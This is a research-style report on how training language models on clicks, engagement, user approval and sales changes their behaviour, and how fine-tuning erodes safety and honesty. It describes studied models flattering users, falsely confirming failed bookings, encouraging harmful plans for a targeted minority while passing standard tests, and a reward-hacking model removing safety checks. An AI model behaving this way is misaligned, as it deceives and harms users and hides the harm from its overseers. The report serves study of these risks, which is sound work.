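Many businesses depend more on returning users than on single sales. They can score a model on whether a user keeps typing, opens the app again the next week or likes a reply. The same person provides these scores repeatedly, and the conversations often reveal that person's moods, opinions and troubles. The model can then earn a higher score without giving better answers, by flattering users, prolonging conversations or treating susceptible people differently from everyone else.

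Companies have published more about training models on clicks, retention and approval than about training them on sales. In most of the published cases, one company trained the model, chose the reward and ran the product, so there was no separate provider to share responsibility. These cases are still the best available evidence of how these rewards affect real users and of what companies choose to measure.

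### Clicks on Facebook advertisements

Ad clicks are the signal closest to a sale, because they come from thousands of strangers rather than one person over time. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train the model behind a tool that rewrites advertisers' copy. Advertisers had long tested several wordings of the same ad while keeping the picture and target audience fixed. These tests gave Meta about 7 million pairs of texts in which one had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) than the other.

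Meta trained a reward model to predict the winner of each pair, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, adding penalties for drift and length. The reward model chose correctly in only about 57 per cent of held-out pairs, not much better than chance, but training on it still changed what people clicked on.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click-trained model raised click-through rates by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per 100 views. Judging by the reported standard error, the true gain could be from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created more ad variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8).

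Jiang and colleagues counted clicks, views, ads and variations. They did not report whether the new texts were accurate, whether the extra clicks led to purchases, or whether people who clicked felt misled. They would have preferred to train on purchases but found them too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could have caught false claims about their products, but they also stood to gain from the extra clicks.

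After enough training steps, the model's text became repetitive or irrelevant even as its predicted click rates kept rising. Meta therefore used a second reward model and a small human comparison to help choose which version to release.

### Longer conversations and returning users

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) reports an early and often-cited experiment at Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that the researchers had fine-tuned on novels. They trained a much smaller model to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and they sent the one with the best predicted reaction, without training the chatbot itself on engagement.

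Irvine and colleagues tested three such predictors for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared each with the same chatbot without a predictor.

| The predictor favoured replies after which users | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

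These are relative changes, so a 30 per cent gain could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 65 instead of 50. Irvine and colleagues do not say which. Their abstract mentions conversations up to 70 per cent longer, but the largest increase in their results is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot.

The predictor that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar split for Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, whose users tended to have fewer sessions if their sessions were very long. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that "engagement" covers at least two targets, conversation length and how often people return, and that a business rewarding one may lose some of the other.

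Irvine and colleagues did not measure harms. They assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but conversation length alone cannot distinguish an entertained user from a lonely or compulsive one.

Meta has since trained social chatbots for engagement on a much larger scale, and did so by changing the model's weights. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Nie and colleagues considered live user signals too noisy for that role, so they used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

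In week-long tests with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8 per cent rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4 per cent rise in how much active users did. The other version reduced use by 2.9 per cent, although the reward model had scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from real users. That version also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model to a point where the reward model was unreliable, and they now treat a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

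Some aspects of the service improved. The rate at which the model broke its character instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in an early version to 5.8 per cent, and wrongful refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. Meta also ran automatic safety checks and adversarial tests before each release. But the twelve measures that Nie and colleagues tracked across all versions cover things like refusals, formatting, tone and emoji, not whether anyone came to depend on a character. A week is also a short time in which to detect such dependence.

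Some evidence suggests that such effects take longer to appear. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an argument about chatbots in mental health, cites a longitudinal experiment in which people continually exposed to a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social contacts and turned less often to close friends and family for advice. Lawsuits over companion chatbots allege much graver harms, which engagement figures would not reveal either.

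### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Approval is easier to train on than retention because it attaches to one reply, but its weakness is that people approve of things for many reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then combined its score with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

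| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model had learned to say farewell. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations that had barely begun, and answered unclear messages with repeated farewells. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Rewarding approval had therefore made the assistant worse at keeping people talking, the opposite of what Chai's predictor did.

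Han and colleagues measured more of the downsides than Jiang or Irvine did. Helpfulness scores fell, and so did safety scores, partly because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Approval rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users can easily mistake a cheerful tone for good advice. However, the helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models and do not show what happened to anyone who followed the advice. The increase in approval was also only 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

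### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of a flattering model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out to hundreds of millions of people on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

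The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the flattery, but it did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

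Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) to weigh against the good results. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Long-term use might not have been a better training signal than thumbs ratings. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in the Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that people given the flattering version were more likely to return daily. If so, rewarding daily return would have favoured the same behaviour as the ratings did.

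OpenAI gave no figures for harm caused by the April update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, New York Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases cannot simply be attributed to the update, because it was public for only a few days and OpenAI's leaders were already receiving worrying emails from users in March.

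Experiments support the mechanism OpenAI suspected. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, including when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. People trusted the sycophantic models more, so a business that rewards a model for users' approval would often be rewarding it for agreeing with them.

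Much of a model's sycophancy may be there before anyone collects a rating. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three families of open models whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Sycophancy arose mainly during the initial training on general text and supervised fine-tuning, not during the later training on preferences. This suggests that a customer's reward may amplify a tendency that the developer put there. The paper doesn't show how much further live ratings from a business's own users could push the model.

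### Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

In the deployments above, the companies could find only what they looked for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built simulated users whose feedback a model could exploit, and checked whether it did. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to train the model to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

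Williams and colleagues used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed but the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
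- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too. The booking case is the most relevant to ordinary commerce because it doesn't require an unusually gullible customer. Anyone might give a thumbs-up to a confirmation message and discover at the airport that it was false.

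It would be unrealistic for every user in the therapy-style chats to give such feedback, so Williams and colleagues made only a small minority exploitable. These few users rewarded the model for encouraging harm, while most marked it down. The background information for the few suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the two groups' backgrounds differed in other ways, without explicit signs of gullibility.

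Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking chats the trained model replaced the outright lie with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that the trained model wrote before replying. That reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who relied on it could be wrongly reassured.

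Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and some of the feedback was contrived. In the advice chats, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the model highly. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. The experiments show that a model can learn to target a minority of users when that minority's feedback rewards it, but not how many real users give such feedback or what a model would learn over months with the same person.

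### Why average scores miss the targeting

The formula for training with a drift penalty of strength β also explains how a model can treat two groups so differently. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. If the reward for an answer depends on who is asking, and the prompt hints at who that is, the best-scoring policy varies its answers according to the hint.

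Suppose that 2 per cent of a chatbot's users are susceptible, and that the base model endorses a harmful plan 1 per cent of the time, regardless of who asks. Susceptible users approve of the endorsement 90 per cent of the time and of honest advice 30 per cent of the time. Other users approve of the endorsement 10 per cent of the time and of honest advice 70 per cent of the time. With approval as the reward and a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a harmful endorsement by about 400 for susceptible users and divides them by about 400 for other users.

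| | Harmful endorsements before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 1% | 80% |
| Other users (98%) | 1% | 0.003% |
| All users | 1% | 1.6% |

A reviewer who read 500 random conversations would expect to find five harmful replies before training and eight afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. A test set without susceptible users would show an almost perfect improvement. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, training would follow the majority's disapproval, and harmful endorsements would nearly vanish for everyone. Personal details in the conversation make the targeting possible, and many businesses supply those details to make their assistants more useful.

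Williams and colleagues found the same problem with real tests. Their trained models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores no longer differed. Adding safety examples to the training sometimes improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. To find that behaviour, a tester would need conversations like those the model had trained on, sorted by type of user, and the customer is usually the one who has them.

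Some models treat vulnerable people differently even before any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal in their instructions, such as selling a more expensive option. Nine open models pushed the goal in 54.1 per cent of replies, compared with 13.9 per cent when they hadn't been given it, and an added incentive raised the figure to 69.3 per cent. Their rate of exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned distress than for otherwise matched customers, and 10.4 points higher for those who mentioned money trouble. For upselling and similar goals, mentioning distress raised the rate by 14.5 points.

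The choice of base model made a large difference. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited people with money trouble less than others. These results come from instructing the models, not training them, but they show the behavior that a customer's fine-tuning would start from. If distressed people also accept more upsells, a sales reward would strengthen a tendency that many open models already have.

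### A balanced reward in a mental-health app

Rewards based on user behaviour do not always make a service worse. The most detailed counterexample comes from Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agree, complain, report an insight, write at length or return days later. They could then reward any mixture of these behaviours, and they tested the mixtures on simulated users before going live.

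Each reward for a single kind of behaviour had a different problem. Rewarding agreement achieved 95 per cent of the best-balanced mixture's predicted gain in retention, but it produced sycophancy. Although users showed fewer signs of distress, this may not have been a benefit, because they also wrote shorter messages and were probably confiding less. Rewarding long messages drew out more distress and rumination. Directly rewarding return visits barely helped, because a single reply has little effect on whether someone comes back.

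A mixture of 26 signals did better. In simulation it raised predicted retention, positive feelings and appreciation without significantly changing distress. Slingshot then trained a model on the replies this mixture ranked higher and tested it on real users. Zhu and colleagues report that retention rose significantly, along with positive behaviours and signs of therapeutic progress such as users gaining insight.

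This is evidence that a company can raise retention without the damage seen in simpler schemes, though six of the seven authors work for Slingshot. Slingshot measured progress from what users wrote in the chat because it found symptom questionnaires impractical at that scale. The training method also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same 26-signal reward through Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm Bedrock uses, the average reply in simulation grew from 116 to 253 words but added little useful content. Users agreed less, reported fewer insights and disengaged more, even though the reward was meant to encourage the opposite.

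## How fine-tuning weakens safety outside the trained task

Most of the experiments on sales and engagement tested a model only on the kind of task it had trained on. But a model uses the same weights for everything it does, so fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the customer never scored and may never see. Researchers have found that a fine-tuned model may stop refusing requests it used to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. They have also found that it may start giving harmful or dishonest answers to ordinary questions unrelated to its fine-tuning, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

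Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions without much changing how it responds to openly harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found this in *An Emergent Mirage* when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on reckless financial advice.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

A customer can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by training GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses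 rated 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 of these most harmful responses, up from 18. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning were consistently among those where the models' safety weakened most. Training settings also affected how much safety weakened, so a customer could make the problem worse through a technical choice that seemed unrelated to safety.

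Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and with 1,000 the rate was 22.1 per cent.

How much weakened safety training matters depends on the product. Few people ask a shoe shop's assistant to write malware. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students, whose owner trusts the base model's safety training and does not realise that fine-tuning has weakened it.

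In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), several of the same researchers argue that offering fine-tuning for a closed model brings its risks much closer to those of an open-weight model, because customers can weaken its safeguards without access to the weights. They advise policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction.

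GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old, but researchers have kept finding the problem elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that Llama 2 became less safe after training on school maths problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar loss of safety in models that process sound, which is relevant to businesses with automated telephone lines.

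Harmless data can also amplify a fault the model already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave harmful responses to 7 per cent of the test prompts. Fine-tuning it on some harmless human-written data raised that figure, and in the worst cases about tripled it. Most of the new harmful responses were of kinds the model had already been giving.

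### Why refusals are easy to lose

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. The simplest is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, while one that starts answering tends to continue. A customer's file typically contains hundreds of examples in which the assistant answers straight away, and training on them can make the model more likely to start answering any request.

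Another explanation is that safety depends on a small share of the weights, which training for an unrelated purpose can disturb. A third is that models are "elastic", so further fine-tuning lets them drift back towards what they learned in their initial training, which used far more text than safety training. Qi and colleagues also suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so rewarding one weakens the other.

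These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the damage can occur even if the customer's file contains no harmful examples. A provider that screens such a file for harmful text would find nothing.

### Narrow training that changes a model's character

Emergent misalignment became widely known through an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. On eight selected questions it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Neither training on secure code nor training on flawed code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, had this effect. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to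 have depended on the assistant harming someone who had not asked for flawed code.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, as measured on 44 test prompts, while training on the matching correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Smaller models are also affected. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

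Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment outside the trained task, as supervised fine-tuning can. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned.

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate the characters who would give such answers, including how they would behave in other situations.

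A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing a careless adviser, who gives bad answers half the time, and otherwise plays a careful one, who gives them 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each bad answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the careless adviser by 50, and each good answer roughly halves them. The careless adviser therefore becomes more likely if more than about 15 per cent of the answers are bad. If the users had asked for flawed answers, a careful adviser would supply them too, so the odds would hardly change. This would explain why Betley and colleagues found no effect from insecure code that users had requested for a security class. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule, and the threshold varies by subject.

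Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about 2 million patterns. One pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Training on bad data had strengthened patterns linked to deception and manipulation, the traits a sales business should worry about most. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the relevant direction in a model's internal activity can be found before any narrow training.

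### How robust the effect is

Whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment depends partly on the share of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, broad misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but for code the bad share had to reach 75 per cent. The internal pattern for the dubious character was already more active at 5 per cent, when misalignment was not yet detectable in the behavioural tests.

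Researchers instructed language models to write the bad answers used in these experiments. Human mistakes seem to be less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed human-written code and answers, fewer than 1 per cent of its responses were misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent. A customer whose chat logs contain ordinary errors therefore faces less risk than the headline results suggest. Logs in which staff routinely misled buyers could pose a greater risk, but the experiment did not include any.

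Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to repair. Training on 120 examples of secure code cut their insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery at first, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent fast recovery disappeared, and further bad training could misalign the repaired model again. They also found that some internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that later training on harmless data only partly restored good behaviour in models that handle images.

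Even a badly affected model can still behave well on some subjects, so a handful of test questions could easily miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

### How little bad data or biased feedback lowers honesty

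In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how amounts of bad data that a customer might include by accident affect a model's honesty. They used two tests. In MASK, a model answers a factual question, then answers it again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and the score is how often it stays honest. DeceptionBench, which has about 180 scenarios, measures how often a model's final answer contradicts what it stated or reasoned elsewhere.

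In an example close to a sales setting, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions mixed with bad medical advice, then had it play a public-relations officer for a wind-turbine company. Its instructions stated that the turbines reached 70 per cent efficiency in real conditions, although the company advertised 95. The model assured an investor that the turbines maintained 95 per cent and invented independent audits to support the claim. The medical data had nothing to do with turbines or selling.

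Hu and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes by mixing 10,000 everyday examples, from Alpaca or Dolly, with different shares of bad medical advice. The table shows some results for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Share of bad samples | Llama: honesty about given facts (Alpaca) | Llama: honesty when asked for disinformation (Alpaca) | Llama: deception rate (Alpaca) | Qwen: deception rate (Alpaca) | Qwen: deception rate (Dolly) |
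|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 0% | 62.8 | 42.4 | 25.7 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | – | – | – |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | – | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 30.6 | – | 19.2 |
| 50% | – | – | 26.7 | – | 25.4 |

Hu and colleagues' best-known claim is that 1 per cent of bad data, or about 100 examples, can cut honesty by more than 20 per cent. The claim rests on their result for Qwen, whose honesty about given facts fell by 25 per cent compared with the model before fine-tuning. For Llama, they report a decline of 8 per cent with the same share of bad data, but their detailed table shows a rise from 47.8 to 50.4. Llama's score did fall by a fifth compared with the version trained on Alpaca alone, which is the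 fairer comparison because the two versions differ only in the bad samples.

Honesty about given facts falls almost steadily as the share of bad data rises, which is the clearest trend. The deception rates are much less consistent. Llama's rate was lower with 5 per cent bad data than with none, and rose clearly only at 30 per cent before falling again at 50. Qwen's rate rose steadily with Alpaca but showed no upward trend with Dolly. Many of these differences are also small in absolute terms. Qwen's increase from 18.9 to 22.8 per cent, for example, is seven more deceptive answers out of 180.

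Harmless data had large effects too. Training Llama on Alpaca with no bad samples raised its honesty about given facts but cut its honesty about statistics from 70.8 to 29.2. Adding 1 per cent of bad data left the statistics score unchanged. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen on only bad medical advice, its score for honesty about given facts fell from 58.8 to about 32, while its score on the disinformation questions rose from 44 to 98. Correct medical advice also raised the disinformation score, to 86, so that score may reflect something other than honesty.

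The results still support the narrower conclusion that a small amount of bad advice on one subject can make some models less honest on others. Tests of general ability would not reveal this loss of honesty. With up to 20 per cent bad data, both models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming.

In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, as a business might with customer ratings. Llama played a therapist in 50 kinds of situations, and GPT-4o-mini played users who rated its replies. Some users were "biased", meaning they wanted approval for a harmful choice such as returning to heavy drinking. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the best-rated conversations and tested its honesty on other subjects.

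Llama's deception rate was 27.9 per cent with no biased users, 30.5 per cent when a tenth were biased, 28.8 per cent when a fifth were, and 36.5 per cent when all were. Its honesty about given facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with 5 per cent biased users. A form of preference tuning reduced that honesty more, to 41.4, but increased deception less when most users were biased. Qwen's results were erratic. After imitation training, it was more honest about given facts with 50 per cent biased users than with none, and preference tuning hardly changed its deception rate.

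The set-up also made the problem more likely, because Hu and colleagues told the assistant what each user wanted and instructed it to maximise that preference. Much of the bad behaviour therefore came from the instructions rather than from what the model learned through ratings. Hu and colleagues also used simulated users and left larger and closed models to future research.

### Whether sales or engagement training has this effect

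Nobody has yet shown directly that fine-tuning a model for sales weakens its safety outside the trained task. El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but they measured harm only in the sales pitches, campaign statements and posts that their models were trained to write. Wei and colleagues' courtroom model also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, but both are persuasion tasks. Neither experiment tested whether a model became less likely to refuse harmful requests or more likely to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects.

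There is slightly more evidence on approval. The experiment with simulated therapy users gives some direct evidence that dishonesty spreads, with the weaknesses already described. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used real feedback. It trained a reward model on votes for about 360,000 Reddit comments, then used that model to train six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion weights. Truthfulness on a standard test of common misconceptions declined in every condition, even when the models were trained only on ordinary chat and not on Reddit conversations. The likely cause is the reward itself, since popular comments are not always true.

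But Scott and Roberts found that rewarding popularity did not make their models generally malicious. Training on ordinary chat reduced toxic language overall and most forms of stereotyping, although racial bias did not improve. Training on Reddit conversations was as likely to increase toxicity as to reduce it. The models had no safety training to begin with, so the experiment could not show whether a popularity reward weakens refusals.

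Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied 11 models that did have safety training, with up to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on approval from simulated users, half of whom favoured harmful or one-sided answers. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy-style chats but more in general advice and political conversations. Most standard safety scores did not predict which models would exploit these users. The harm they measured was again in the trained tasks, so the results do not show that it spreads to other tasks.

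Safety training may protect a model during Group Relative Policy Optimization because the model learns only from its own answers to each prompt. If that training has made harmful answers rare, they are seldom rewarded. Training methods that use answers from other sources can bypass this protection. A shop that trains a model on old sales conversations may therefore face a different risk from one that uses a grader to score the model's own answers, even if both want more purchases.

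Research on reward hacking gives the best reason to expect wider damage. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks because its grader did not detect the cheating. It gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Eshuijs and colleagues, found broader misalignment after reward hacking in a developer's own training environments. A purchase predictor that cannot detect false claims creates a similar opportunity to cheat.

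Other work confirms that habits spread from one kind of conversation to another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on customer-service tasks, some of which required follow-up questions. The model then asked unnecessary questions in unrelated conversations, and its developers had to add penalties to stop it. Good habits can also spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour improved a model across a range of other tests. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness did not have that effect, so the improvement depended on the reward.

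The risk from sales training probably depends on how often it reinforces a false claim. In El and Zou's experiment, GPT-4o flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the trained models' pitches. That is far below the share of bad data that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but above the lowest share that affected honesty in Hu and colleagues' tests. Fabrication was far more common in the courtroom game. If sales training does change a model's wider character, the change would most likely appear when fabrication is reinforced that often. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same shopping conversations, rewarding one for sales and the other for accuracy, and compare how they behave on other tasks.

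## What providers test before a fine-tuned model can be used

OpenAI and Microsoft screen a customer's training data automatically, test the finished model, and refuse to release it if it fails. They test for obviously harmful text, such as threats, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Neither company lists deception among the categories it tests, so a model that has learned to invent product features could pass.

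### A job's path through OpenAI's checks

If the shoe shop asks OpenAI to train a model on its 1,200 successful sales conversations, OpenAI screens the file when the shop starts a job, not when it uploads the file, according to OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning. Large files take longer to screen. Once a file passes, the shop can use it in later jobs without waiting again. OpenAI also screens the separate file of test prompts.

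If the training file fails, the fine-tuning job stops. A customer reproduced OpenAI's refusal message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum. According to the message, either the file contains too many examples that break OpenAI's usage policies, or it is meant to make the model produce output that breaks them. Polite conversations about running shoes would probably pass both tests, even if some exaggerated the shoes' grip.

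Training then runs, and OpenAI tests the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, which also apply after reinforcement fine-tuning:

- hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- expressions of intent to self-harm, and encouragement or instructions to do it
- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda, meaning support for ideologies that OpenAI's policies rule out
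- advice that breaks those policies
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any one category. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can add training examples to correct the problem. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the test questions, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the tests are. When a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI also screens the saved copy for safety before the customer can use it.

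Testing the finished model can reveal damage that screening the training file would miss. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless examples can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. If the shop's model began explaining how to shoplift, it could fail the category for illicit acts even though nobody mentioned shoplifting in the sales conversations.

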